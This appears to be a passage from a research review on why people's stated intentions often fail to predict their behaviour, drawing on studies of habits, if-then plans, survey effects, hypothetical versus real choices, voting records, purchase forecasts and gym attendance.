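According to habit theory, control passes gradually from intention to habit as someone repeats an act in the same setting. Intention should therefore matter less for acts that people perform often and in stable surroundings. Two earlier meta-analyses, including Webb and Sheeran's, found this pattern. In the studies that Hagger and colleagues pooled, habit predicted behaviour better for acts that easily become habits (185 studies) than for other acts (82 studies), and better for simple acts than for complex ones, which is consistent with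 the theory. But contrary to the theory, the effect of intention was about the same size in all these groups.

When the researchers considered habit and intention together, each had a small effect on average. Hagger and colleagues suggest this is because any group includes some people who have formed the habit and others who have not. A more direct test of the theory would track the same people's intentions and habits while they took up a new behaviour.

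Most of the studies measured habit with a questionnaire about how automatic or routine an act feels. The link between habit and behaviour was stronger when the questionnaire also included a question about how often the person performed the act, partly because that question measures past behaviour as well as habit.

Habit was more strongly linked to behaviour in studies with follow-ups of more than four weeks than in shorter ones, whereas the link between intention and behaviour did not differ. A survey meant to predict someone's routine some months ahead should therefore cover habits as well as intentions. Habit will probably be a poorer guide after someone moves house or changes jobs, because the situations that prompted the behaviour may be gone.

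### If-then plans

An implementation intention is a plan to do something in a particular situation, in the form "If situation X arises, then I will do Y". The woman's intention to exercise three times a week doesn't specify when or where she will start each session. An implementation intention could specify this for one session: "If I come home from work on Tuesday, then I will put on my running shoes."

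Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, explain that such plans may work by making the chosen situation easier to notice and linking it strongly to the act. When the woman comes through the door on Tuesday, she should think of her running shoes without having to make another decision. The plan is meant to work like a habit, but without months of repetition.

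In an experiment that Wieber and colleagues describe, participants had the goal of collecting a food coupon on their way from the laboratory to the cafeteria. Some also planned when, where and how they would do it. Everyone then took a test in which they had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Those with a plan were faster at recognising words that described the situation they had planned for, and 80 per cent of them collected the coupon, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Once the researchers allowed for recognition speed, the plan no longer had a significant effect on collecting the coupon. This would fit with the plan working by making the situation easier to notice, although people who recognised the words quickly may have been paying more attention to the whole task.

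Another experiment tested the association between a situation and the planned act. Participants planned to press a button especially fast whenever they saw the made-up word "avenda". Flashing "avenda" for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for people to be aware of it, then made participants faster at recognising the word "press".

Not every laboratory test has found that planning helps. In *The Best Laid Plans*, Sas, Hamilton and Hagger (2022) asked 142 students to press a key when they saw a number and to do nothing when they saw a letter. Half of them formed a plan to respond particularly fast to the number 5 and recited it at least ten times, while the others wrote the number down five times. The plan had no effect on reaction times. The researchers had hoped to recruit 200 students, so they could have missed a small effect, but they had modelled the task on an earlier experiment in which planning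 had sped up responses.

### How well plans work

The claim that plans are highly effective comes mainly from Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). Across 94 tests, people who made plans did better than those who did not by an average of d = 0.65. The effect is impressive because most control groups already had the same goal and lacked only the plan.

In a 2002 experiment described by the news site Silicon Canals, Milne, Orbell and Sheeran randomly divided 248 British students into three groups. The first only kept track of their exercise, and 38 per cent later reported exercising at least once. The second received material that strengthened their intentions, but only 35 per cent reported exercising. The third received the same material and also wrote down the day, time and place of a session in the following week, and 91 per cent reported exercising.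 The study lasted two weeks and relied on self-reports, and students who had just written down a commitment may have been reluctant to admit that they had not kept it.

Newer reviews mostly find smaller effects. The largest, by Sheeran and colleagues, covered 642 tests, and Silicon Canals reports average effects of 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were strongly motivated. The average effect for if-then plans alone was 0.43, but Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, argue that this figure comes disproportionately from laboratory studies. A plan counted as if-then only if its wording was available, which is more common when researchers supply the plan than when patients write their own.

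*Action and Coping Planning for Health Behaviour Change*, a review by Crawshaw, Squires and colleagues, pooled 266 randomised trials published up to November 2020, with 369,930 participants. It distinguished action plans, which specify when and where to act, from coping plans, which prepare for obstacles. Action plans had an effect of 0.37 on self-reported behaviour in the first month. Combining the two had an effect of 0.29 after one to six months. Objective measures gave similar results but came from fewer trials.

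Publication bias accounts for some of the decline since 2006. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Melum and Martiny-Huenger report that successive meta-analyses of research on diet put the effect of planning at 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, and that correcting the last figure for publication bias reduced it to 0.12. Their own review included only strict if-then plans and control groups that were also encouraged to eat more fruit and vegetables. Across 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults, people with plans reported eating 0.29 more portions a day, or about 23 grams.

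Excluding weak studies can raise an estimate as well as lower it. In the 2026 meta-analysis *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, the average effect was 0.31. Excluding small studies with unusually large effects lowered it to 0.18, while excluding studies at high risk of bias raised it to 0.52. Because these two reasonable ways of selecting the evidence move the result in opposite directions, the average of 0.31 is not a reliable guide to how large an effect a plan would have in a new setting.

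Large field trials have been more disappointing. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, asked gym members to choose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks. A control group wrote down the days they had exercised in the previous two weeks. Planning had no positive effect on gym visits, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out anything more than a small one. The members had taken the planning task seriously, and most believed that planning helps.

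The gym plans were much like the plan in the 2002 experiment, where 91 per cent of students reported exercising. The results could have differed because the students reported their own behaviour, had to exercise only once, and had not already joined a gym. Melum and Martiny-Huenger would not count a day and a time as a strict if-then plan, because a clock is easy to overlook and "go to the gym" still requires preparation. That objection to the gym plans is reasonable, but it applies equally to the plan in the 2002 experiment.

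Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education*, tested several short exercises in online courses, including one in which students described when and how they would fit the course into their lives. According to Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, the study involved almost 250,000 students, and the same team's smaller studies had found impressive effects on completion. This time, the planning exercise increased students' activity in the first few weeks but did not make them more likely to finish. Kizilcec and colleagues warn that the average effect of such exercises can shrink to about a tenth of its original size when researchers extend them to many different courses.

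Plans seem to be most useful for a single act with an obvious occasion, such as collecting a coupon on the way to lunch. They address forgetting and missed opportunities, which matter most when there is only one chance to act. They do much less for an effort that must last months, because planning when to act cannot prevent boredom, illness or a change in working hours. A timetable alone is therefore unlikely to be enough for people who intend to exercise but do not.

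### How a question can change behaviour

Asking people about their future behaviour can change it, even if they receive no advice or help. Psychologists call this the question–behaviour effect. In one study, researchers asked some students about their intentions to exercise. Two months later, 26 per cent of those students reported exercising, compared with 14 per cent of the control group.

The effect in that example is larger than usual. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, pooled 116 tests with 54,985 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.24, or 0.15 after correcting for publication bias. If 40 per cent of people would have acted without being asked, an effect of 0.15 would raise that to about 47 per cent, and 0.24 to about 51 per cent.

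The effect was no smaller when researchers measured behaviour objectively (0.25) than when they used self-reports (0.19). The questions therefore seem to change what people do, as well as what they later say they did. In a study of blood donors, the effect was still present after 12 months.

The wording of the question may also matter. Questions that asked people to predict what they would do had an average effect of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for questions about intentions, where the margin of error included zero. One possible reason is that people have to consider whether a behaviour is feasible when they predict it, but can intend it without doing so. But most of the tests compared asking a question with not asking one, rather than comparing the two kinds of question directly, so the difference could also come from the behaviours and samples studied. Only 15 of the 116 tests used questions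 purely about intentions.

Researchers do not know why the effect occurs. A question might bring people's attitudes to mind, make them uncomfortable about not living up to their own standards, or lead them to imagine the act so that it later comes more easily. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations, but few experiments had measured the processes directly, so they relied mostly on their own ratings of the studies. The effect was larger among students and for behaviours that are easy and socially desirable. For risky or undesirable behaviours, the average effect was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

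The question–behaviour effect complicates the use of surveys as forecasts, because people who answer a survey may then behave differently from people who do not. Suppose a company asks 1,000 of its 100,000 customers whether they will buy a new product, and later finds that 47 per cent of those 1,000 bought it. If the survey raised the figure from 40 per cent, a forecast based on those 1,000 people would overestimate sales to the other customers by about 7,000. The company can check for this by choosing the 1,000 at random and comparing their purchases with those of customers it did not ask.

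For desirable behaviours, the effect tends to bring what people do closer to what they said, so it does not explain why they fall short of their intentions. Follow-up studies may therefore underestimate how much a survey of intentions would overstate the wider population's behaviour. This bias is probably small compared with the gap between intentions and behaviour. In the 2013 exercise data, the share of people who intended to reach the recommended level was 33 percentage points higher than the share who reached it. Even if the questions had raised the result by 7 points, most of the difference would have existed without them.

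A company that builds digital twins from long interviews faces the same difficulty. The interview may change what the participants do, and the customers whose behaviour the company wants to forecast have not been interviewed.

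## Experiments comparing hypothetical and real choices

When a study records people's intentions and checks their behaviour later, illness, a new job or a change of mind can stop them from doing what they intended. Some experiments shorten or remove this delay by presenting the same choice as both hypothetical and real. If the answers still differ, forgetting and changed circumstances are unlikely to be the main reason.

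In the simplest design, one group says what it would do and another actually makes the choice. Comparing the groups' averages shows whether people overstate their generosity or spending, but it can't show whose predictions were wrong, because nobody both predicted and acted. Other researchers ask the same people to do both, so they can check each person's answer against that person's choice. However, answering the question may change the choice, which is known as the question–behaviour effect.

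### Predictions about oneself and about others

In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) studied why people expect to behave better than their peers. In one experiment, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive for the American Cancer Society, and how many of their fellow students would. Dunning (2013) reports in *The paradox of knowing* that 83 per cent said they would buy one, while the students expected only 56 per cent of their peers to do so. Only 43 per cent bought a daffodil, so the students overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and their peers by 13.

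A laboratory Prisoner's Dilemma game gave a similar result. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Eighty-four per cent of participants said they would cooperate, and they expected 64 per cent of others to do so. In fact, 61 per cent cooperated.

People's predictions of their own behaviour can also depend on details that have no effect on what they do. ScienceBlog (2001) describes an experiment in which students could take an unpleasant task themselves or leave it to someone else. Many predicted that they would take it, particularly if the other person was a 10-year-old girl. Most students who actually had to choose gave themselves the easier task, and did so equally often whether the other person was the girl or another student.

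People who overestimate their good behaviour may still know something about how they differ from others. In a voting study that Dunning describes, people's predictions of whether they would vote correlated at 0.51 with whether they did. Those who said they would vote were therefore more likely to do so, even if the group as a whole overestimated its turnout. But strangers who knew only five facts about a person's view of the election predicted almost as well, with a correlation of 0.48.

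### Choices that hurt someone

The largest gap between hypothetical and real choices comes from *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012). The researchers gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to weaken or prevent an electric shock to another person. At the end, a random draw would multiply whatever they had kept by up to ten. The other person was working with the researchers, and the participants watched recordings of earlier shocks that they believed were live. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

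The people who played for real kept £12.52 on average, while those who read the description said they would keep £1.53. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 per cent wrongly predicted that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real, although people's predictions about others had been fairly accurate in the daffodil study.

The two groups had slightly different choices, however. The real players could pay part of the cost in each round, whereas the readers were asked whether they would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep it. The readers had no obvious way to choose a compromise, such as paying for half of the protection. The average of £1.53 is about what would result if two of the 26 readers had kept all their money and the other 24 had kept nothing.

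FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more detailed hypothetical versions. One used a longer description, and another had people work through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the most realistic version, participants also met the other person and felt a sample shock. It differed from the real game only in having imaginary money, imaginary later shocks and no video. People kept more money at each step, and the amount they kept in the most realistic version did not differ significantly from the real game. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the sparse description and the all-or-nothing question, rather than from the lack of real money. However, with only 15 people in the hypothetical version and 20 in the real one, the comparison could have missed a difference of a few pounds.

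Real stakes do not always make people behave worse. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) adapted the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one other person. In their laboratory, 192 students had 20 seconds to decide whether to let a painful shock reach a cage of five mice or press a button to redirect it to a single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students answered a written version. Neither group had anything to gain from either option. Students were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five in the laboratory than on paper. Only 16 per cent of those in the laboratory let the shock reach the five mice, while 34 per cent of those who answered the written version said that they would.

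The laboratory choice may not have felt entirely real to the students. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would follow, they answered 55 per cent on average. However, excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results. Most students had also felt very uncomfortable, which suggests they took the possibility of a shock seriously.

The students had also answered ten imaginary dilemmas about people. Their answers predicted what they said about the imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what they did in the laboratory. Evans and Brandt (2019) tested the difference between these two links and found that it was not significant, so the results do not establish that the answers predict words better than acts. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study had been too small to settle the point. The answers did predict how much doubt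 and discomfort the students felt when they made the real decision.

A later experiment by Bostyn's group, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used real shocks and human volunteers. Its 794 participants could let two people receive a shock or redirect it to a third person. According to the paper's abstract, answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

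Each participant faced the decision twice, and about a third chose differently the second time, mostly to share out the pain. Bostyn writes that people's first decision gave no indication of their second. If a real choice does not predict the same person's next choice, a questionnaire from two weeks earlier is unlikely to do much better. However, the second choice was not quite the same as the first, because some of the volunteers had already received a shock.

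### What people say they would pay

Economists call the difference between stated and actual payments hypothetical bias. It became a practical problem after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, when lawyers had to put a value on cleaning up the Alaskan coast. A clean coast has no market price, so researchers had to ask people what it was worth to them.

Researchers can use a lottery to find out what someone will really pay for an ordinary product. A woman states the highest price she would pay for a mug, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she must buy the mug at that price, and otherwise she can't buy it. If the mug is worth $8 to her, her best strategy is to say $8. If she says $12, she may have to buy it for $11, and if she says $5, she may miss the chance to buy it for $6. In the hypothetical version, she answers the same question but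 never has to pay.

The size of the bias depends on what people are valuing. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average. The bias was larger for expensive products and speciality goods. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) describes a review by the economists Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu of 132 studies, in which people said they would spend almost twice as much as they did. Schmidt and Bijmolt's review covered only private goods, while Penn and Hu's was not limited to shopping, which probably explains part of the difference.

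Researchers can ask people directly, "What is the most you would pay?", or have them choose repeatedly between products with different features and prices, and then work out from these choices how much each person would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the bias was about 10 percentage points larger with the second method, even though it looks more like shopping. Many marketing researchers prefer that method because the direct question draws attention to the price.

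They also found a larger bias when the same people gave both the hypothetical and the real price than when different people gave each. If people mainly wanted to appear consistent, the bias should have been smaller when the same people gave both.

Researchers have several ways to reduce the bias. In "cheap talk", they tell participants that people tend to overstate what they would pay and ask them not to. In an approach known as consequentiality, they stress that honest answers are important. They may also ask people how certain they are, and adjust or discount the uncertain answers. The last column of the table applies the reductions that Crane reports to an invented case in which people say they would pay $20 for something but actually pay $10.

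| Correction | Reduction in the gap | Stated payment after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $20.00 |
| Cheap talk | 41% | $15.90 |
| Stressing consequences | 95% | $10.50 |
| Certainty question | 99% | $10.10 |

Loomis (2014) also concludes that certainty scales can bring stated payments down to the level of actual cash contributions. But the figure for certainty questions is less impressive than it looks, because the researcher has to choose a cut-off for certainty, and *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (2023) notes that several are possible. Someone who already knows the actual payments can choose a cut-off that fits them. A company with a new product has no sales to compare, so it may choose one that is too strict or too lenient.

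Cheap talk may also work better than its average effect suggests. Penn and Hu (2019) found that it was more effective for public goods and where hypothetical bias was larger (*Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*). Some experiments may have found no benefit because there was little bias to remove.

Real payments in these studies are also imperfect evidence of ordinary spending. Participants often know that researchers are watching, and Hu warns in Crane's article that the true gap might therefore be larger than the experiments indicate.

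### Why people misjudge what they will do

People seem to attribute their own behaviour to their character and intentions, while recognising that circumstances influence everyone else. Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism". He describes an experiment in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. People put their own chance of helping at about 90 per cent, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected the presence of others to reduce helping among their peers from 72 to 50 per cent. Helping actually fell from 50 to 23 per cent. People greatly overestimated how often their peers would help, but they came close to predicting the size of the group's effect, which they missed completely when predicting their own behaviour.

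The same neglect of circumstances can lead people to turn down help. In another study, participants thought that a service offering savings tips and regular monitoring of their finances would hardly affect whether they kept to a budget, because they believed that depended on how strongly they intended to save. They expected the service to make other people 17 per cent more likely to succeed. When the researchers randomly assigned people to the service, it made them about 11 per cent more likely to succeed.

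The tendency to idealise oneself may be partly cultural. At a summer school in Mallorca, children predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later they had the chance to do so. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups correctly predicted what other children would give.

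Feelings are also hard to imagine at full strength. According to The Jury Expert (2012), imagining an event typically produces a weaker bodily reaction than the event itself would. A student who reads about the mice, for example, has no timer counting down in front of her. The results of FeldmanHall and colleagues fit this explanation, since hypothetical choices came closer to real ones as the situation became easier to picture.

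Some people may answer in ways that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Bostyn and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why people chose differently in hypothetical and real dilemmas, but did not test it. It is a plausible explanation for the daffodil result, because people could sound generous by saying yes without spending anything. It explains the pain experiment less well. Participants in the most realistic hypothetical version said they would keep more money than those who had only read about it, even though they had met the person they were supposedly hurting and so had more reason to seem kind.

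People also neglect circumstances when they predict how long a task will take, and psychologists call the resulting optimism the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their final-year theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and only about 30 per cent finished by their predicted date. Even their estimates for how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible averaged only 48.6 days. When making such predictions, people concentrated on how they planned to do the work and gave little thought to how long similar work had taken them before. In a further experiment, the optimism largely disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the current task.

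### A wrong forecast, a false answer or a failed intention

Three students could each say they will buy a daffodil and then not buy one, for different reasons. Ella makes a mistaken forecast, expecting to buy one but finding at the stall that she would rather keep her money. Tom gives a false report, saying yes to seem generous when he never expected to buy one. Nadia sincerely intends to buy one and still wants to on the day, but fails to because she leaves her purse at home.

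The results would look identical in a table of predictions and purchases, but the remedies differ. Ella might predict better if the researcher described the stall in detail or asked her what other students would do. An anonymous questionnaire, or a small payment for accurate predictions, would give Tom less reason to exaggerate. Nadia made a firm decision but didn't carry it out, so she needs a reminder rather than better questions.

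Experiments that leave no time between the decision and the act largely exclude cases like Nadia's, but they are less good at distinguishing Ella's case from Tom's. Comparing public with anonymous answers would help, as would asking people separately what they intend to do and what they expect to do. Most of the percentages in this research combine all the reasons that people's answers differ from their actions, so the 40-point error for daffodils does not mean that 40 per cent of the students lied or deceived themselves.

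### When hypothetical answers predict well

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) retested 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley problems four to five years earlier. In the new version, the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses instead of killing people, and they could do nothing or pull a lever to send it down a side track. Their earlier answers were statistically significant predictors of their later choices. Personality traits that had been linked to the imaginary choices did not show the same links to the choices about money.

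Statistical significance alone doesn't show how accurately the earlier answers would predict an individual's choice. About 80 per cent of the participants scored in the top or bottom quarter of a personality scale. If such people hold more definite moral views, their choices may be easier to predict than those of a typical sample.

Dickinson's real task closely resembled the imaginary one. In both, people decided whether to pull a lever, and the number of people who would lose on each track varied. The decision-maker's own dollar was always safe, so selfishness could not make real choices differ from imagined ones. In the most realistic hypothetical version of the pain game, people likewise faced the same decisions, in the same room and over the same 20 rounds, as those who played for real.

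A hypothetical question therefore seems to predict behaviour best when it reproduces the details of the actual decision and when the real situation does not add a strong new temptation or pressure. Matching the details seems to matter more, because answers in the realistic hypothetical version of the pain game matched real behaviour even though the real players could gain up to £200. But only the group averages matched. Each version used different people, so the experiment could not show whether any one person would have kept the amount they said they would.

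### The 2025 dispute over climate action

The difference between what people say they will do and what they actually do became the subject of a public disagreement in 2025. In May, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) published *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, an online study of nearly 8,000 people that compared ways to encourage them to drive less, eat vegetarian meals, donate or share petitions. The researchers measured what people said they intended to do, and acknowledged this as a limitation.

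In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, a letter published in July 2025, Dablander, Lange and colleagues objected that the original paper's title and abstract described these intentions as action. They cited a study in which only 12.8 per cent of households that intended to protect themselves against heat went on to do so. Their more serious objection was that the message that raises intentions most need not be the one that changes behaviour most, even if people with stronger intentions act more often. Attending a protest takes time and may be risky, unlike agreeing in a survey to join one.

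Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Dablander et al.*, answered that intentions are useful for choosing which treatments are worth an expensive test of behaviour. Both letters used much the same estimates of how well intentions predict behaviour. Sinclair and colleagues noted that the study had targeted actions people considered relatively easy, for which intentions should predict behaviour better. They also corrected one of the critics' examples, a video that had produced very little climate activism. The video had not raised intentions, so it could not show that raised intentions fail to produce action.

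Effects on intentions can help rank treatments by their effects on behaviour, but only roughly. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, the two effects had a correlation of 0.57, so Dablander and colleagues went too far when they wrote that nobody had shown that they go together. But those experiments covered many different behaviours, and the correlation is too weak to support a precise ranking. Of two experiments picked at random, the one that raised intentions more will also have changed behaviour more about 69 per cent of the time, if both effects follow bell-shaped distributions. For two treatments with similar effects on intentions, a ranking based on those effects would be little better than a guess.

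The study's results are therefore a reasonable basis for deciding what to test next, but its title claims more than the researchers measured. Sinclair and colleagues wrote that they were already trying to replicate their leading treatments with measures of behaviour over time. Such a test can show whether those treatments change what people do. To find out whether the treatments that did best on intentions also do best on behaviour, the researchers would also have to test some of the treatments that had done badly.

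## Surveys checked against records of voting, buying and gym visits

Election offices in the United States keep lists of who voted, shops record sales, and gyms log members' visits, all for purposes other than research. Researchers who match these records to survey answers do not have to rely on people to remember what they did or admit what they failed to do. The records also cover ordinary life rather than laboratory tasks, and they can run for years.

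Matching survey respondents to records introduces errors, because researchers often have to find each person by name, age, sex and telephone number. For surveys before the 2008 US presidential election, Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, could match 93 per cent of interviews when callers had taken names from the voter list, but only 54 per cent when they had dialled random numbers. Counting unmatched people as non-voters would make respondents look less reliable than they are, while leaving them out makes the sample more selective. When Pew Research Center used voter files to screen volunteers for an online survey, the survey's error rose slightly, because the matching mostly removed good respondents, such as people who had declined to give their name or address.

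Records also do not show why people acted as they did. A voter file can show that a woman who said she would vote did not, but it cannot show whether she forgot, fell ill, changed her mind or never meant to vote.

### Voting

Rogers and Aida compared voter files with 29,403 interviews conducted before the 2008 presidential election, a 2009 election in New Jersey, and the 2011 recall elections for state senators in Wisconsin. The New Jersey sample was unusual because it consisted of Black and Hispanic citizens who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, and the callers were trying to encourage them to vote.

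| | 2008 presidential | 2009 New Jersey | 2011 Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes, but no record of voting | 13% | 54% | 17% |
| Said no, but voted | 55% | 29% | 40% |
| Correct guesses, following each person's answer | 86% | 52% | 80% |
| Correct guesses, same guess for everyone | 86% | 59% | 78% |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's figures and leave out people who gave less definite answers. The same guess for everyone is that all will vote in 2008 and in Wisconsin, and that nobody will vote in New Jersey. A forecaster who knew only roughly how high turnout would be could therefore have done about as well as one who asked every person, and better in New Jersey.

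In 2008 and in Wisconsin, a "no" was less reliable than a "yes", the opposite of the pattern for exercise. High turnout explains much of this. In 2008, 84 per cent of the sample voted, so even people who were much less likely to vote than average often did. Most of the errors still came from people who said they would vote. More than 1,200 people who said they were "almost certain" to vote have no record of voting, while only 201 people said they would not vote, and about 110 of them did.

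Rogers and Aida could not establish why so many people voted after saying they would not. Some may have said no to end the call, but this was probably not common, because people who said no voted less often than those who gave themselves a 50-50 chance (55 per cent against 67 per cent). Others may have wanted to express disgust with politics, or failed to foresee the excitement of election day. The answers became no more accurate over the five months before the election, which counts against the idea that people answered too early.

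People's past behaviour predicted their turnout better than their stated intentions did. The next table gives the variance explained (strictly, a similar measure for yes-or-no outcomes) in models that also included age and gender.

| Information in the model | 2008 presidential | 2009 New Jersey | 2011 Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | 4.0% | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Past voting | 10.8% | 5.5% | 18.1% |
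| Both | 12.3% | 6.9% | 22.1% |

Adding past voting to self-prediction tripled the variance explained in 2008, slightly less than doubled it in New Jersey and raised it by about 60 per cent in Wisconsin, although Rogers and Aida write that it more than doubled in all three elections. Past voting was the better predictor each time. In 2008, 76 per cent of people who had voted in both previous general elections but said they would not vote this time did vote, compared with 65 per cent of those who had voted in neither but were almost certain that they would vote. The difference was larger in New Jersey (66 against 40 per cent) and in Wisconsin (82 against 56 per cent), although the groups of regular voters who said they would not vote were small, at 70 to 122 people.

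People could have used their past behaviour to predict their own voting. In Wisconsin, 80 per cent of respondents correctly recalled whether they had voted in an election that April, and respondents' recollections predicted whether they would vote in the next election about as well as their stated intentions did. But asking about the April election first did not improve their forecasts, which were right 80 per cent of the time in either order. The callers did not ask anyone to connect the recollection with the coming election. In research on the planning fallacy, making that kind of connection led students to more realistic predictions.

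The errors also distort estimates of who will vote. In 2008, 58 per cent of actual voters had registered with a party, compared with 42 per cent of non-voters. But people who said they would vote were almost as likely to have registered with a party as people who said they would not. People not registered with a party, younger people and Black respondents were more likely to say they would vote and then not do so. A pollster who interviews only people who say they will vote will therefore include too many people from these groups.

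How someone says "yes" may predict their behaviour better than the answer itself. *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, by Rogers, reports two studies of about 7,500 people in total. Most people who said they would vote did not, but those whom the callers rated "100% likely to vote" were twice as likely to vote as those whom the callers thought unlikely to. The callers seem to have picked up signs of uncertainty and deception, so some of the people who said yes probably already had doubts.

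Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed people after the 2024 presidential election and counted someone as a voter only if they said they had voted and a commercial voter file had a record of it. This excludes false claims of having voted, but it checks a report of past behaviour, not an intention. The public broadcaster KPBS (2025) reports that the survey covered almost 9,000 voters and also asked non-voters whom they would have chosen. Based on those answers, Donald Trump would have won by three percentage points if everyone eligible had voted, instead of by 1.5. Voter files cannot check that result because the non-voters' choices are hypothetical.

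One study of the same election did question people beforehand. The advocacy group States United's *When Americans Trust Elections, They Are More Likely To Vote* found that people more confident that their vote would count as they intended were more likely to have a record of voting. But confidence is an attitude rather than a stated intention, and regular voters may simply trust elections more.

### Buying

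Companies rely heavily on what people say they will buy. In a study cited in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012), 70 to 90 per cent of market research firms' clients said they regularly measured purchase intentions. A typical question asks how likely someone is to buy a product within a given number of months, with five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy".

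Forecasters discount these answers using what earlier respondents did. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people say they will definitely buy, 300 say they probably will, and 500 are less positive. If 60, 20 and 4 per cent of people who gave those respective answers last time went on to buy, the forecast is 120 + 60 + 20 = 200 buyers, although 500 people gave a positive answer. Another method subtracts last year's error. If the average stated chance of buying was 30 per cent last year and 20 per cent of people bought, the forecaster subtracts 10 percentage points from this year's average.

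Both methods assume that the overstatement stays the same. They also need earlier cases in which somebody tracked the purchases of people who had answered a survey. According to MarketingProfs, the forecasting service BASES obtains its conversion rates this way, and the rates may be too high for the public because of the question–behaviour effect.

Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, conclude that questions about probabilities are more useful than yes-or-no questions. Someone with an old car may have no plan to replace it but know that it could break down. Suppose 40 of 100 people who intend to buy a product do so, as do 60 of 900 people with no plan to buy. Most sales then come from people who did not intend to buy, even though those who did were six times as likely to. Exercise is different, because hardly anyone exercises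 regularly without intending to.

Purchase intentions can improve on forecasts made from the sales figures a company already has. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, compared forecasts based on intentions with a simple rule that sales will stay as they were, or continue part of a clear trend. They used three sets of data on car purchases in France and the United States and four on US subscriptions to wireless telephone services. Four methods of correcting intentions all gave more accurate forecasts than the rule, and averaging the four forecasts reduced the error by about a third. In the French data, where about 20 per cent of the sample bought a car each year, the average error fell from 0.66 percentage points to about 0.46.

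An earlier study by Lee, Elango and Schnaars had found the opposite for cars and houses, and applying either team's methods to the other's data did not change the result. The sources of the sales figures may explain the conflict. Lee and colleagues used trade and government publications, while Armstrong and colleagues mostly asked the same people later whether they had bought. The Armstrong result could partly reflect self-reports, or the effect of the first interview on later purchases. Armstrong and colleagues checked their result for wireless services against a separate sample of households and market-level data, and intentions still did better. This is the strongest evidence for using intentions, but it covers only one fast-growing service.

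Armstrong and colleagues expect intentions to predict best when the purchase is important, the person has a plan and can carry it out, and new information is unlikely to change it. Purchases of expensive, familiar products over short periods meet these conditions, but purchases of new products often don't. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that people carried out their intentions less often for really new products than for improved versions of existing ones, and that the difference grew with time. But intentions don't always help more over shorter periods. In the wireless data, they helped most over six months, less over two, and least over twelve, though the twelve-month result comes from only four forecasts.

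The rate at which stated intentions turn into purchases may also differ between kinds of product. *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* found that purchases rose linearly with stated intentions for durable goods, but the relationship had a different form for branded packaged goods.

### Gym visits and overvaluing the present

The way gym members choose to pay suggests how often they expect to go. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the contracts and daily visits of 7,752 members of three New England gyms. Staff swiped each member's card while the member exercised, so the records were unusually accurate.

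During their first six months, members who paid the full monthly fee spent about $75 a month for an average of 4.4 visits, or more than $17 per visit. They could have bought a ten-visit pass for $100, or $10 per visit. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less for the same number of visits with passes. Over a whole membership, the average member who started on a monthly contract paid about $600 more than they would have with passes.

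The gym records contain no stated intentions. In a separate survey of 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while the average in the New England records was 4.2. The gap suggests that gym users greatly overestimate how often they will go, but the forecasts came from a small group of people who were not the ones in the records.

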